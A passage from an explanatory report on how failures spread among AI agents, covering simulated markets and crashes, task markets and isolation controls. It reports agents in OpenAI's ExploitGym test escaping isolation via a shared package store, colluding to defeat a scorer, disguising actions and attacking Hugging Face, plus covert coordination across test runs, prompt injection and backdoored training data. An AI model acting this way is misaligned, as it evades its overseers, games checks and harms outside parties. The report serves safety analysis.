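The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek R1. They calculated expected payoffs, so the default risk hardly affected them. They all made the same correct choice when θ was below 0.5 or above 0.77. Between those values they split, even though they had identical instructions and Anand and colleagues had set the randomness of their output to zero. Their written reasoning showed different beliefs about the other investors. Some expected everyone to stay, some expected everyone to play safe, and others assumed that the two choices were equally likely.

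Private information made the agents' reasoning more alike. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, every agent chose to redeem if its reading was below a threshold. According to the bulletin, such signals lead the models to take the same action, but the working paper reports at least one case where they did not. At θ = 0.55, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings fell on different sides of the threshold. These findings come from a single language model, three repetitions and instructions that described the payoffs in full, so they do not show that language models in general would make different choices from one another in a crisis.

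The findings of Ross and Anand can both be true because their agents faced different problems. In the share market, the agents had an estimate of the value to compare with the price, and the misleading comments gave them all the same reason to reject it. In the fund, the best choice for intermediate values of θ depended on what the other investors did, and the instructions gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other. The copies of DeepSeek also agreed when one choice was clearly best.

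The two studies also measure agreement differently. Suppose two models each sell in 70% of cases after bad news and in 30% after good news. If Ross and colleagues averaged enough answers, they would find a perfect correlation between the two models, because both models' average behaviour changes in the same way. Anand and colleagues would find that a group of such agents splits 70 to 30 after either kind of news. Agents that disagree with one another can still move a large market together, because their individual differences mostly cancel out while the shift from 30% to 70% affects the price.

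### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, estimated how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its holding had already lost money.

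Wang and Saxena also tested the models on real hoaxes, and the models sometimes seemed cautious only because they remembered the hoax. When Gemini was given a false 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account that named Barack Obama, it sold in 28% of cases and recognised the hoax in most of the others. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which agents bought and sold at the measured frequencies. The share was worth $100 throughout, and each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other traders, who knew the value, bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below $100. A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash.

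The false headline barely moved a market without agents. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300. The other two models gave similar results. In a check with 200 agents, Luna made each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs, as it had with the measured frequencies.

The speed of selling explains only part of the fall. The headline reached an average of 14 in every 15 agents, so 200 DeepSeek agents would sell about 56,000 shares in four minutes. The other traders buy shares at that rate, 233 per second, when the price is $2.90 below the true value, so a steady flow of sales would lower the price by only about 3%. But each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and each order moved the price more as the market became volatile. When the agents split their sales into four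 orders, or when volatility no longer increased an order's effect on the price, 200 agents caused no crashes.

The threshold of 100 to 300 agents applies only to a thinly traded share, for which sales of about $12 million over ten minutes lower the price by 2.6%. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of every run, though 600 still crashed it in 97%. Mixing the three models gave little protection from the headline, because all three tended to sell when they read it.

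The headline crash is mostly a common-cause failure, because most of the agents would have sold even if the price had not moved. Wang and Saxena produced a clearer cascade without any headline. An outside investor sold enough shares to lower the price by 2.6%. DeepSeek agents whose holdings had lost money then sold too, and 300 of them turned the fall into a crash in 94% of runs. Luna agents had no such effect because they did not trade on price changes alone.

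In a larger sale modelled on the Flash Crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%, because they could sell sooner as the price dropped.

### Pauses, limits and checks on the news

US exchanges have a rule meant to interrupt such falls. In the version that Wang and Saxena simulated, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with a false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell with the price.

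Wang and Saxena also tested three controls that operate outside the language model. An order freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits capped each agent's holding and stopped the agent from trading once its loss exceeded 3% of a full holding. A news check kept agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, except in the first row.

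| Control | False headline | Moderate outside sale | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The news check removes the common cause in the headline case but does not stop agents from selling in response to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. The order freeze works in all three cases because it responds to the fall in prices, whatever caused it.

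Stop-loss orders, a different kind of loss limit, made matters much worse. Many investors use these orders, which automatically sell a holding once its price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered still more. A limit that stops an agent from trading keeps it from adding to the fall, whereas a stop-loss forces it to sell and push the price down further, as with the borrower in the ten-agent example.

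The order freeze sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily. In an average calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The Gemini agents were halted more often because their purchases moved the price more. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 per hour and still prevented most of the damage.

The controls also helped when bad news was true. When the share's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

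The main weakness of these tests is that the simulated market always contains buyers who know the share's true value and keep buying as its price falls. In May 2010, many of the usual buyers withdrew. When Wang and Saxena halved the buyers' demand, the large outside sale alone lowered the price by 18.4%. The freeze and hard limits still kept the agents from making that fall much worse, but could not replace the missing buyers.

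## How a faulty goal spreads when agents trade tasks

In a task market, an agent that hires another tells it what to do, whereas in an asset market one agent's error reaches the others as a price and each decides how to respond. The hiring agent sets a goal, a test of completion and a payment. Suppose a purchasing agent's goal is to get a list of reliable suppliers. It tests whether every supplier on the list answers an enquiry within ten seconds, and pays $20 for a list that passes. A seller whose list passes earns the $20 even if some of the suppliers are unreliable.

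A task market also differs from a fixed chain of command. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation within a hierarchy, where a coordinating agent assigns work to sub-agents, from delegation between agents of equal standing. The teams in which Xie and colleagues planted errors had fixed members, so an error could not spread beyond the team. In a task market, a seller can finish a job for a manufacturer and start one for a lender a minute later, so an error could spread from one buyer to the next. Tomašev and his co-authors also note that buyers can check some results automatically, such as a mathematical proof, while open-ended research requires a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Buyers can't easily check a seller's reliability before it has delivered anything, so they may rely on something easy to measure, such as reply time.

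In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a simulated task market with 25 agents running on five language models. Each agent receives tasks such as data queries and document editing, and must offer them to the others. It chooses among sealed bids by price, proposed method and past record. The winner does the work at its own expense. The buyer inspects the result without seeing its true score, and pays between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the software removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. This market has most of the features a faulty test would need to spread, though Liu and colleagues did not plant one.

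### From one buyer's test to another buyer's loss

Two sellers bid for the purchasing agent's job. The careful seller looks up each supplier's stock and past deliveries, which costs it $15 per list. The quick seller sends every supplier an automatic enquiry and keeps those that answer in time, which costs it $1 per list. The careful seller's lists often fail the test because some sound suppliers reply slowly. The quick seller's lists always pass, and it could charge $10 and still make more profit than the careful seller would at $20.

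If the quick seller learns from its earnings, it will keep using this method. The method can also spread without any learning, because owners run more copies of the agents that make money. If 10% of sellers use the method at first and multiply 1.5 times as fast as the others, they will make up 56% of sellers after six rounds of copying and 81% after nine.

The lender then posts its own job, to find out which loan applicants are sound businesses. The quick seller wins it, sends each applicant an enquiry, and reports that those that answer are "responsive and verified". The credit agent, which has never dealt with the purchasing agent or seen the ten-second test, approves their loans.

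This remains an argument, since no published experiment appears to have followed a faulty test from one buyer through a seller to another. The fault spreads only if sellers serve several buyers, carry a method from one job to the next, and meet buyers who do not check the work independently. If a quick seller serves ten other buyers, uses the shortcut on half of their jobs, and 60% of those buyers accept the result unchecked, it passes bad work to 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 of them. If any of the three factors is zero, the damage stays with the manufacturer.

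Even then, the faulty test has reached only the customers of sellers that already use the shortcut. It spreads further if those customers also start using it to decide which reports to pay for. For example, the lender's agent might come to treat the phrase "responsive and verified" as the mark of a good report and reject reports from careful sellers that lack it.

### What buyers reward and what they notice

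The best evidence that agents reward the wrong trait comes from *Magentic Marketplace*, the Microsoft simulation described earlier, in which the first offer had an advantage. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the most balanced case, it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of the search results hardly mattered to the leading models, so the advantage came from answering quickly. Consumers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

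These buyers used speed to choose a seller, not to judge finished work. The market was also static, and no agent learned from past deals, so the experiment could not show whether businesses would become faster and worse. Because every model had the bias, a market full of such buyers would reward speed even if no buyer influenced another. By the cut-off test, that would be a common-cause failure, because removing the purchasing agent would leave the quick seller with plenty of other customers.

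In Diagon, buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures but struggled with work in between. For results that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was 0.16, so quality accounted for less than 3% of the variation in payment. Some of this weakness is statistical, because correlations shrink when results differ little in quality. Buyers also paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of the adequate work. Such errors weaken the reward for quality, but they would favour a particular shortcut only if buyers consistently preferred its results.

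A field trial with real goods suggests that people may not notice when their agents get them worse deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025, without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some people had the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

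In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The board matched his tastes, which the agent could roughly infer from a ten-minute interview, but he did not need a second one. He could see the mistake as soon as he collected the board, but the lender cannot tell that a report on a borrower is wrong when the report arrives. Nearly all the trades in the trial were for goods, and each agent worked for one person, so the trial could not show a method spreading from one buyer to another.

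Buyers may also choose sellers that tend to make the same mistakes they do. When Liu and colleagues let agents see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and the quality of the work did not improve. This could keep a faulty test within one family, but buyers there would probably be less likely to catch it, because similar models often choose the same wrong answers.

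### How far sellers carry a method

An AI agent can work for many buyers at once more easily than a human contractor can. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a job platform called AI-Work and varied how many jobs each agent could hold. When agents could hold many, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work.

The number of job types also affected inequality. In a version with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.70 with a single type of job. It was 0.24 with 64 types, because the platform tracked reputation separately for each skill and agents could specialise. A specialist in checking suppliers might serve forty manufacturers and never work for a lender, so its shortcut would do widespread damage in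 one trade but not spread to another. The argument about the five firms therefore depends on agents being generalists.

The least certain step is whether a generalist would use the shortcut in a new field. Agents with a memory imitate their own past runs, including bad ones, as the memory experiments described earlier showed. But a request to assess a borrower looks different from a request to list suppliers, and an agent may treat it as a new problem. If the seller erases its memory after each job, or follows the lender's instructions closely, the purchasing agent's test won't spread to the lender's jobs. Copying by owners would still make shortcut sellers more common, but they would harm the lender only if their method also applied to its jobs.

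Agents in Diagon keep memories between rounds, and a copied agent inherits its parent's model and skills. Researchers could therefore give a few buyers the ten-second test, score the work that the other buyers receive, and compare those scores with runs in which the same few buyers used a sound test. Until someone does this, the transfer of a test between buyers is an inference from the observed bias in the choice of sellers and the observed poor judgement of middling work.

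### Copied reputations and hidden subcontractors

A reputation score can carry the result of a faulty test to buyers who have never used it. In AI-Work, each job adds a score *y*, between 0 and 1, to two running totals:

*r* ← λ*r* + *y* and *s* ← λ*s* + (1 − *y*)

An agent's public reputation is (*r* + *Wa*)/(*r* + *s* + *W*), where *r* and *s* are the positive and negative evidence about the agent, *a* is the community's average, and *W* is the weight given to that average. The factor λ, set to 0.85 in one set of simulations, reduces the weight of older evidence. Chiu and colleagues used real performance as the score, so the agents' reputations were sound.

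Suppose instead that buyers supply the scores, and that four in five use the ten-second test. The quick seller passes with those buyers and fails with the rest, while the careful seller does the opposite. With *W* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the quick seller's reputation settles around 0.76 and the careful seller's around 0.24. AI-Work usually ranks bids by reputation^0.6 / price^0.4, apart from a random component. The careful seller would have to charge about 18% of the quick seller's price to rank equally. Buyers with a sound test also see these scores, and may follow them against their own evidence, as in an information cascade.

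In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose reputations made of signed digital certificates. A marketplace might certify that a seller completed a job, and later buyers could verify the certificate. This would help against forged reputations, which can influence buyers. In Magentic Marketplace, for example, invented awards and customer reviews increased payments to the businesses that displayed them when weaker models were buying, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. But the quick seller's certificates would be genuine, because it did complete the jobs according to the purchasing agent's test.

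Subcontracting makes the test harder to question. Suppose the seller that the manufacturer hires subcontracts the work by posting a new job that asks for suppliers that answer within ten seconds. The subcontractor never learns that the manufacturer wanted reliable suppliers, so it has no reason to object to the test. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, warns that current agents carry out any request that does not break a clear rule, so small mismatches of intent can pass quickly down a chain of agents. The paper recommends that agents question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person. But the request to the subcontractor is clear, and only the agents above it in the chain could notice that the request omits reliability.

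Payment can strengthen the effect along the whole chain. *Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes passing credit for the final result back to every agent that contributed, so that useful agents earn more and specialise. If the buyer at the top judges the result by reply time, every agent below it earns credit for finding quick repliers. The subcontractor may then offer the same service to the lender, with a good record and no record of where its method came from.

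### Proposed safeguards for agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify agent markets by whether they were designed or arose by accident, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how much they and the human economy affect each other. They expect current trends to produce an accidental, highly permeable market, and argue for designing one instead. A companion proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), sets out four layers of protection: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Neither paper reports experiments.

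Several of the market rules would not stop the ten-second test. Under one, a program releases payment only after an AI judge confirms that the work meets the contract, but the judge would correctly confirm that every supplier answered in time. Another makes sellers forfeit a deposit if an overseer finds them malicious or negligent, but the quick seller did what the buyer asked. Automatic halts respond to signs such as a sudden surge in transactions, and a method that spreads through ordinary jobs at a normal pace might not trigger them.

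Other safeguards fit the problem better. A tamper-proof record of decisions would let an investigator trace the lender's bad loans back through the subcontractor to the purchasing agent's job. *Distributional AGI Safety* also recommends monitoring agents with changing metrics that they cannot see, as in a financial audit, because agents learn to satisfy any fixed metric. An auditor that sometimes compared supplier lists with actual deliveries would expose the shortcut.

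Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need development, and that careful agents cost more to run and may lose business to reckless ones unless buyers can recognise and pay for safety. They expect the layers together to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. An AI judge, an overseer and a monitor built on similar models may have correlated failures.

### When competition removes bad work

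One objection is that a seller whose lists are full of bad suppliers will lose its customers, and Diagon offers some support for this. The market produced better completed work than agents that did all their own tasks, and 1.58 times as much value per completed task after computing costs. The comparison may overstate the market's advantage, because tasks that attract no bids wait until their reward rises, so the mix of completed tasks may differ. Agents that paid their contractors fairly also tended to end up richer.

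Competition improves work when pay depends on its real quality. The simulated market AI-Work normally paid a fixed fee for each job. Under that rule, GPT-5 won 14.2% of the market with an average reputation of 2.80 out of 5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash won 10.9% with the best reputation, 3.36. When Chiu and colleagues multiplied the fee by the quality of the work, agents spent more time training and the market did better overall. When they revealed earlier winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. The simulation supplied the quality score, which was correct by design. If the score had measured reply time instead, the same contract would have rewarded agents for training to find quick repliers.

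A buyer with a sound way of checking must also use it often enough. At a fee of $20, the shortcut costs a seller $1 instead of $15, a saving of $14. If a seller who is caught loses the fee and $50 in future profit, honest work pays better only when the buyer catches more than 14/70, or 20%, of shortcuts. If the seller has no future business to lose, the buyer must catch more than 70%. And if the contract guarantees half the fee, as in Diagon, a seller with no future business who is caught every time still earns $9 ($10 − $1) from the shortcut, compared with $5 from careful work.

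Harsher competition made Diagon's market worse. When Liu and colleagues removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, the quality of work and the agents' wealth both fell steeply. This may be partly because agents that expect to disappear soon have less to gain from a good record, but the faster turnover also broke up established trading relationships.

The manufacturer could meet these conditions fairly easily if it blames the list and not just the supplier, because missing deliveries reveal a bad list within days. The lender may wait six months for a borrower to default. In that time, a seller that completes ten jobs a day will finish about 1,800 more jobs.

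## Isolating systems from one another

A lender that must wait six months to learn that a report was wrong can protect itself by limiting what reaches its credit agent. Isolation means removing or filtering the links through which a faulty pattern could pass. A firm can cut one link and leave the others open, as the table shows for the five firms.

| Link cut | What stops | What still gets through |
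|---|---|---|
| Messages | The purchasing agent can't tell the credit agent that a supplier is dependable | The same judgement, if both agents read one supplier file |
| Shared memory | The agents can't read or change one another's stored notes | Messages, and any copies an agent made earlier |
| Observation | The freight agent can't see which suppliers win orders | Notes about those orders, and prices that the orders have raised |
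| Training data | The insurer's next claims model won't learn from purchasing logs | The rule in models that the insurer has already trained on the logs |
| Market access | The purchasing agent's orders can't raise quick repliers' prices | Orders from other firms' agents with the same bias |

Shared memory is easy to overlook because a file can mislead agents long after anyone last mentioned it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for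 the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Closing the group chat after the first day would have left the file in place.

A firm can also cut a link for only part of a decision. If the lender has three credit agents vote on a loan, it can hide each agent's first answer from the other two, as Reid and colleagues suggest. Each first answer then reflects that agent's own reading of the evidence, and the agents can copy one another only in later rounds.

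### How many links to cut

Suppose each affected system reaches six others, and a quarter of those adopt the faulty pattern. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the spread grows. With four contacts the number is 1, and with fewer than four the spread dies out.

A filter can have the same effect without closing any link. If it stops a share *f* of the faulty messages, the reproduction number falls to 1.5 × (1 − *f*), which is below 1 once *f* exceeds a third. A system with 20 contacts would need a filter that stops more than 80% of them. The message checks described earlier suggest that strong filters are feasible, at least in small teams.

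The timing of the cut matters too. Suppose one system starts the spread and nobody intervenes for five rounds. About 21 systems then have the pattern, eight of which adopted it in the latest round. If the firms cut every link at that point, the total stays at 21. If they only reduce contacts from six to three, the spread dies out, but about 23 more systems adopt the pattern first.

The average number of contacts can make a network look safer than it is. Suppose 95 of 100 systems have two contacts each, the other five have 22, and the links run both ways. The average is three, which looks safe. But a system with 22 contacts has eleven times as many links through which the pattern can arrive, so the systems it reaches have about 9.3 contacts on average. One of those contacts passed the pattern on, leaving 8.3 others. A quarter of 8.3 is about 2.1, so the pattern spreads quickly. If the firms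 cut the five busiest systems back to two contacts each, the figure falls to 0.25.

### What isolation leaves in place

Isolation does not prevent failures that have a common cause. If a flaw in a shared base model makes all five agents err together once in 500 days, they will still do so after the firms have cut every link between them. Shared surroundings can also make agents fail together. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that many agents may work in one company's code or read the same popular website. Anything there that leads agents astray can affect all of them at once, even if they exchange no messages.

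Isolation also blocks corrections and warnings. In the example above, an affected system might reach three others a day for the two days before a correction arrives, or six in total. If the firm halves the daily contacts and corrections travel over the same links, the system reaches only 1.5 others a day, but it may take four days to learn of its mistake. It then still reaches six, so the spread is slower but eventually just as large. A firm can avoid this by keeping a separate route for warnings. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents share an environment agree to report incidents to one another, which would let the manufacturer's staff warn the lender even if their agents could not communicate.

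Agents may also find links that nobody planned. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Some instances used accounts that other agents had created. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions led an agent to open a new chat connection to an attacker. A list of intended links would have missed both connections.

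### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The largest known failure of isolation between AI agents began in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, each in its own environment and meant to have no contact with the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

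The agents communicated through a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline and tightened access after heavy activity by agents had made it unavailable. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave notes.

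Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. One of them posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched new groups of agents on 10 and 11 July.

In less than four hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). As METR understands it, OpenAI's automatic scorer would have accepted these answers. But the agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The agent that had started the board passed this belief on to a newcomer, which became the main coordinator.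 From 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the board went into ways to defeat this check, which apparently did not exist. The attack grew out of this work.

The coordinator spread goals as well as beliefs. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the coordinator. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack.

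Agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Anderson notes that one agent, in reasoning that OpenAI later published, justified continuing with the words "peers doing it". Some agents had seen a correct answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they ran experiments that could ruin their own results but give the others useful information. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

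### Spread or common cause?

The cut-off test is whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been unable to contact one another. Some of their behaviour needed no contact. On 8 May, before the first note appeared, an agent with an impossible task in a training run tried to get around its restrictions. Five days later, another agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file because it thought its exercise might have come from there. The impossible tasks were therefore a common cause, since they gave many agents the same reason to look for a way around the rules.

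The agents also had a common origin. OpenAI attributes most of the incident to a single internal research model, which it was testing under reduced safeguards. Agents built on that model had trained while the earlier message board existed. Anderson adds that OpenAI believes training models to work under a coordinating agent also played an important role. That training may have made them more willing to defer to other agents. Copies of a model trained this way might look for a board and follow instructions posted there without one copy having to persuade another.

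Other parts of the behaviour clearly passed between agents. They posted login details and working methods on the board, and agents in separate tests used what they found there. METR found that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. Without the board, many agents would still have tried to cheat, and a few might have reached Hugging Face by themselves, but hundreds would have been much less likely to attack the same company within three days.

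The contribution of contact is hard to quantify. By the formula given earlier, the share of failures due to a link is (*p* − *q*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of agents on the board that joined the attack, about 58%, and *q* is the share of those agents that would have attacked without it. If *q* were 5%, contact would account for 91% of the participation, but if it were 30%, contact would account for only 49%. Agents that never found the board give a poor estimate of *q*, because many of them had tasks they could solve honestly. Anderson notes that agents probably discovered the board only if they were already exploring ways to cheat, and may have been more open to influence because it justified what they were already doing. A fair comparison would require rerunning the 1,200 agents' tasks, with the same models, in environments with no shared store.

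Shared training complicates the test further because it may have carried the pattern from earlier agents to later ones. If the May and June runs rewarded agents that got help from the board, later versions of the model could have learned to look for one. The imagined cut would then have to come in May, since removing the board in July would leave the learned habit in place. OpenAI's account establishes that the training and the board overlapped in time, but not that the training taught agents to look for a board. METR's investigation did not cover the training incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

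The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. If METR is right, the false belief about the scorer was a major cause of the attack. The cut-off test is inconclusive for that belief, because agents could get it from the paper or from one another.

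METR's evidence has gaps as well. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. The data was missing a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

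### Automatic halts

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff who investigated found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI did not detect the July activity until the 19th, six days after the attack had ended and too late to prevent it by cutting the link.

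An automatic halt takes this decision away from staff. A program monitors a measure of activity, such as the number of messages per hour, and suspends agents or their links when the measure passes a threshold. The isolation is temporary, so the firm keeps the benefits of contact the rest of the time. It is hard to choose a threshold that stops real cascades early without stopping ordinary work too often.

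Cascades are rare, so even an accurate rule for halting the agents will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cascade begins in one hour out of 1,000, and a rule catches 95% of cascades but also halts the agents in 1% of ordinary hours. In 1,000 hours it will halt them about 11 times, ten of them without cause. If a timely halt prevents all the harm from a cascade, the rule is still worthwhile when a cascade would do more than about 11.5 times as much harm as a halt.

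A firm could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second warning sign, but the failure would spread further in the meantime. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.5, one more round before the cut would raise the number of affected systems from 21 to 32. A firm could instead ask a person to confirm each halt, but Reid and colleagues warn that people who face repeated requests for approval eventually approve them by reflex. Similarly, someone who has dismissed ten false alarms may well dismiss the eleventh alarm.

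Halts can cause serious harm if many systems stop at once. Suppose 50 carriers each use a freight agent that stops unnecessarily in 1% of hours. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.5 agents are idle at any time, and customers can easily turn to another carrier. If all 50 agents use the same rule and the same data, they stop together for about 88 hours a year. The safety device is then a common cause of failure, and hospitals waiting for medicines may suffer more from the halt than from the error it was meant to contain.

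Partial halts can also start a cascade. When half the carriers stop, their customers move to the other half, whose agents may then exceed their activity limits and stop too. Power grids can fail in the same way. A restart carries a similar risk if every agent returns with a backlog of orders that looks like another emergency. Carriers could reduce these risks by using different triggers, letting agents finish deliveries already under way, and restarting them at different times. In the simulated share market described earlier, the order freeze stopped only the AI agents while other buyers kept trading, which probably helped the freeze work.

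Some agents create helper agents to do part of a task, and these can keep running after the agent that created them has stopped. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that every shutdown command also reach the helpers, and that helpers have a time limit in case it does not. They suggest that operators of shared environments keep the trigger conditions secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below the thresholds. They also acknowledge that these thresholds are hard to set.

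When a pattern spreads across several platforms, no single operator can halt it everywhere. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt and businesses lost money as a result.

### Controls for agents that belong to different firms

Reid and colleagues group their proposals by who can carry them out. An organisation that controls all the agents can cut any link. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each needs the others' agreement to control the shared links. If agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, an organisation can only restrict its own agents, for example by limiting their tools and treating everything they receive as untrusted.

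Reid and colleagues' main proposal for messages is to replace free text with a fixed form. In their hypothetical example, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney, and the booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent ask. The evidence for this control is mostly indirect. Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' finding that about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, and a study by Barrak in which later agents corrected only a small share of earlier agents' errors. These findings show that the problem exists, but not how much of it a form would remove.

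A form that only asked whether a supplier was reliable would also do little against the purchasing agent's rule, because the agent would enter "yes" and pass its error on to the credit agent. The form would have to ask for evidence, such as the date of the last stock check. Even then, firms may understand the same field differently, so Reid and colleagues recommend that they also agree on what key terms mean.

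For shared memory, the report recommends recording who created each file and on what evidence, and regularly checking stored facts against an outside source. In the AI Village, such a record would have shown that Sonnet had created the contact file itself. Reid and colleagues consider it one of several measures that would have helped, though none would have fully solved the problem. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is based on one case, and nobody reran the experiment with the record in place.

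The proposals for markets include automatic halts and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. In the example given, shopping agents all switch to the cheapest insurer, push up its price and then move together to the next one. A delay would give insurers time to respond before the agents all arrived. Support for halts comes largely from an analogy with stock exchanges, but the simulated crashes showed that a halt there can fail to trigger when agents' sales arrive gradually.

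Training data receives less attention, although the danger is well documented. Reid and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues in which corrupting a small part of an agent's training data planted a hidden behaviour that survived later training. The agent then leaked confidential information in more than 80% of attempts. Most of the report's controls act on running agents, and by then such a behaviour is already in the model.

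The report offers these measures as options that could in principle address each failure, and each organisation can decide whether the harm it faces justifies the effort. The lender can introduce a form that demands evidence on its own and with little effort, since it can refuse any report that leaves the stock-check field blank. A joint halt would need the manufacturer, the insurer and every marketplace they use to agree in advance on who may order it.

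## Staggered rollout

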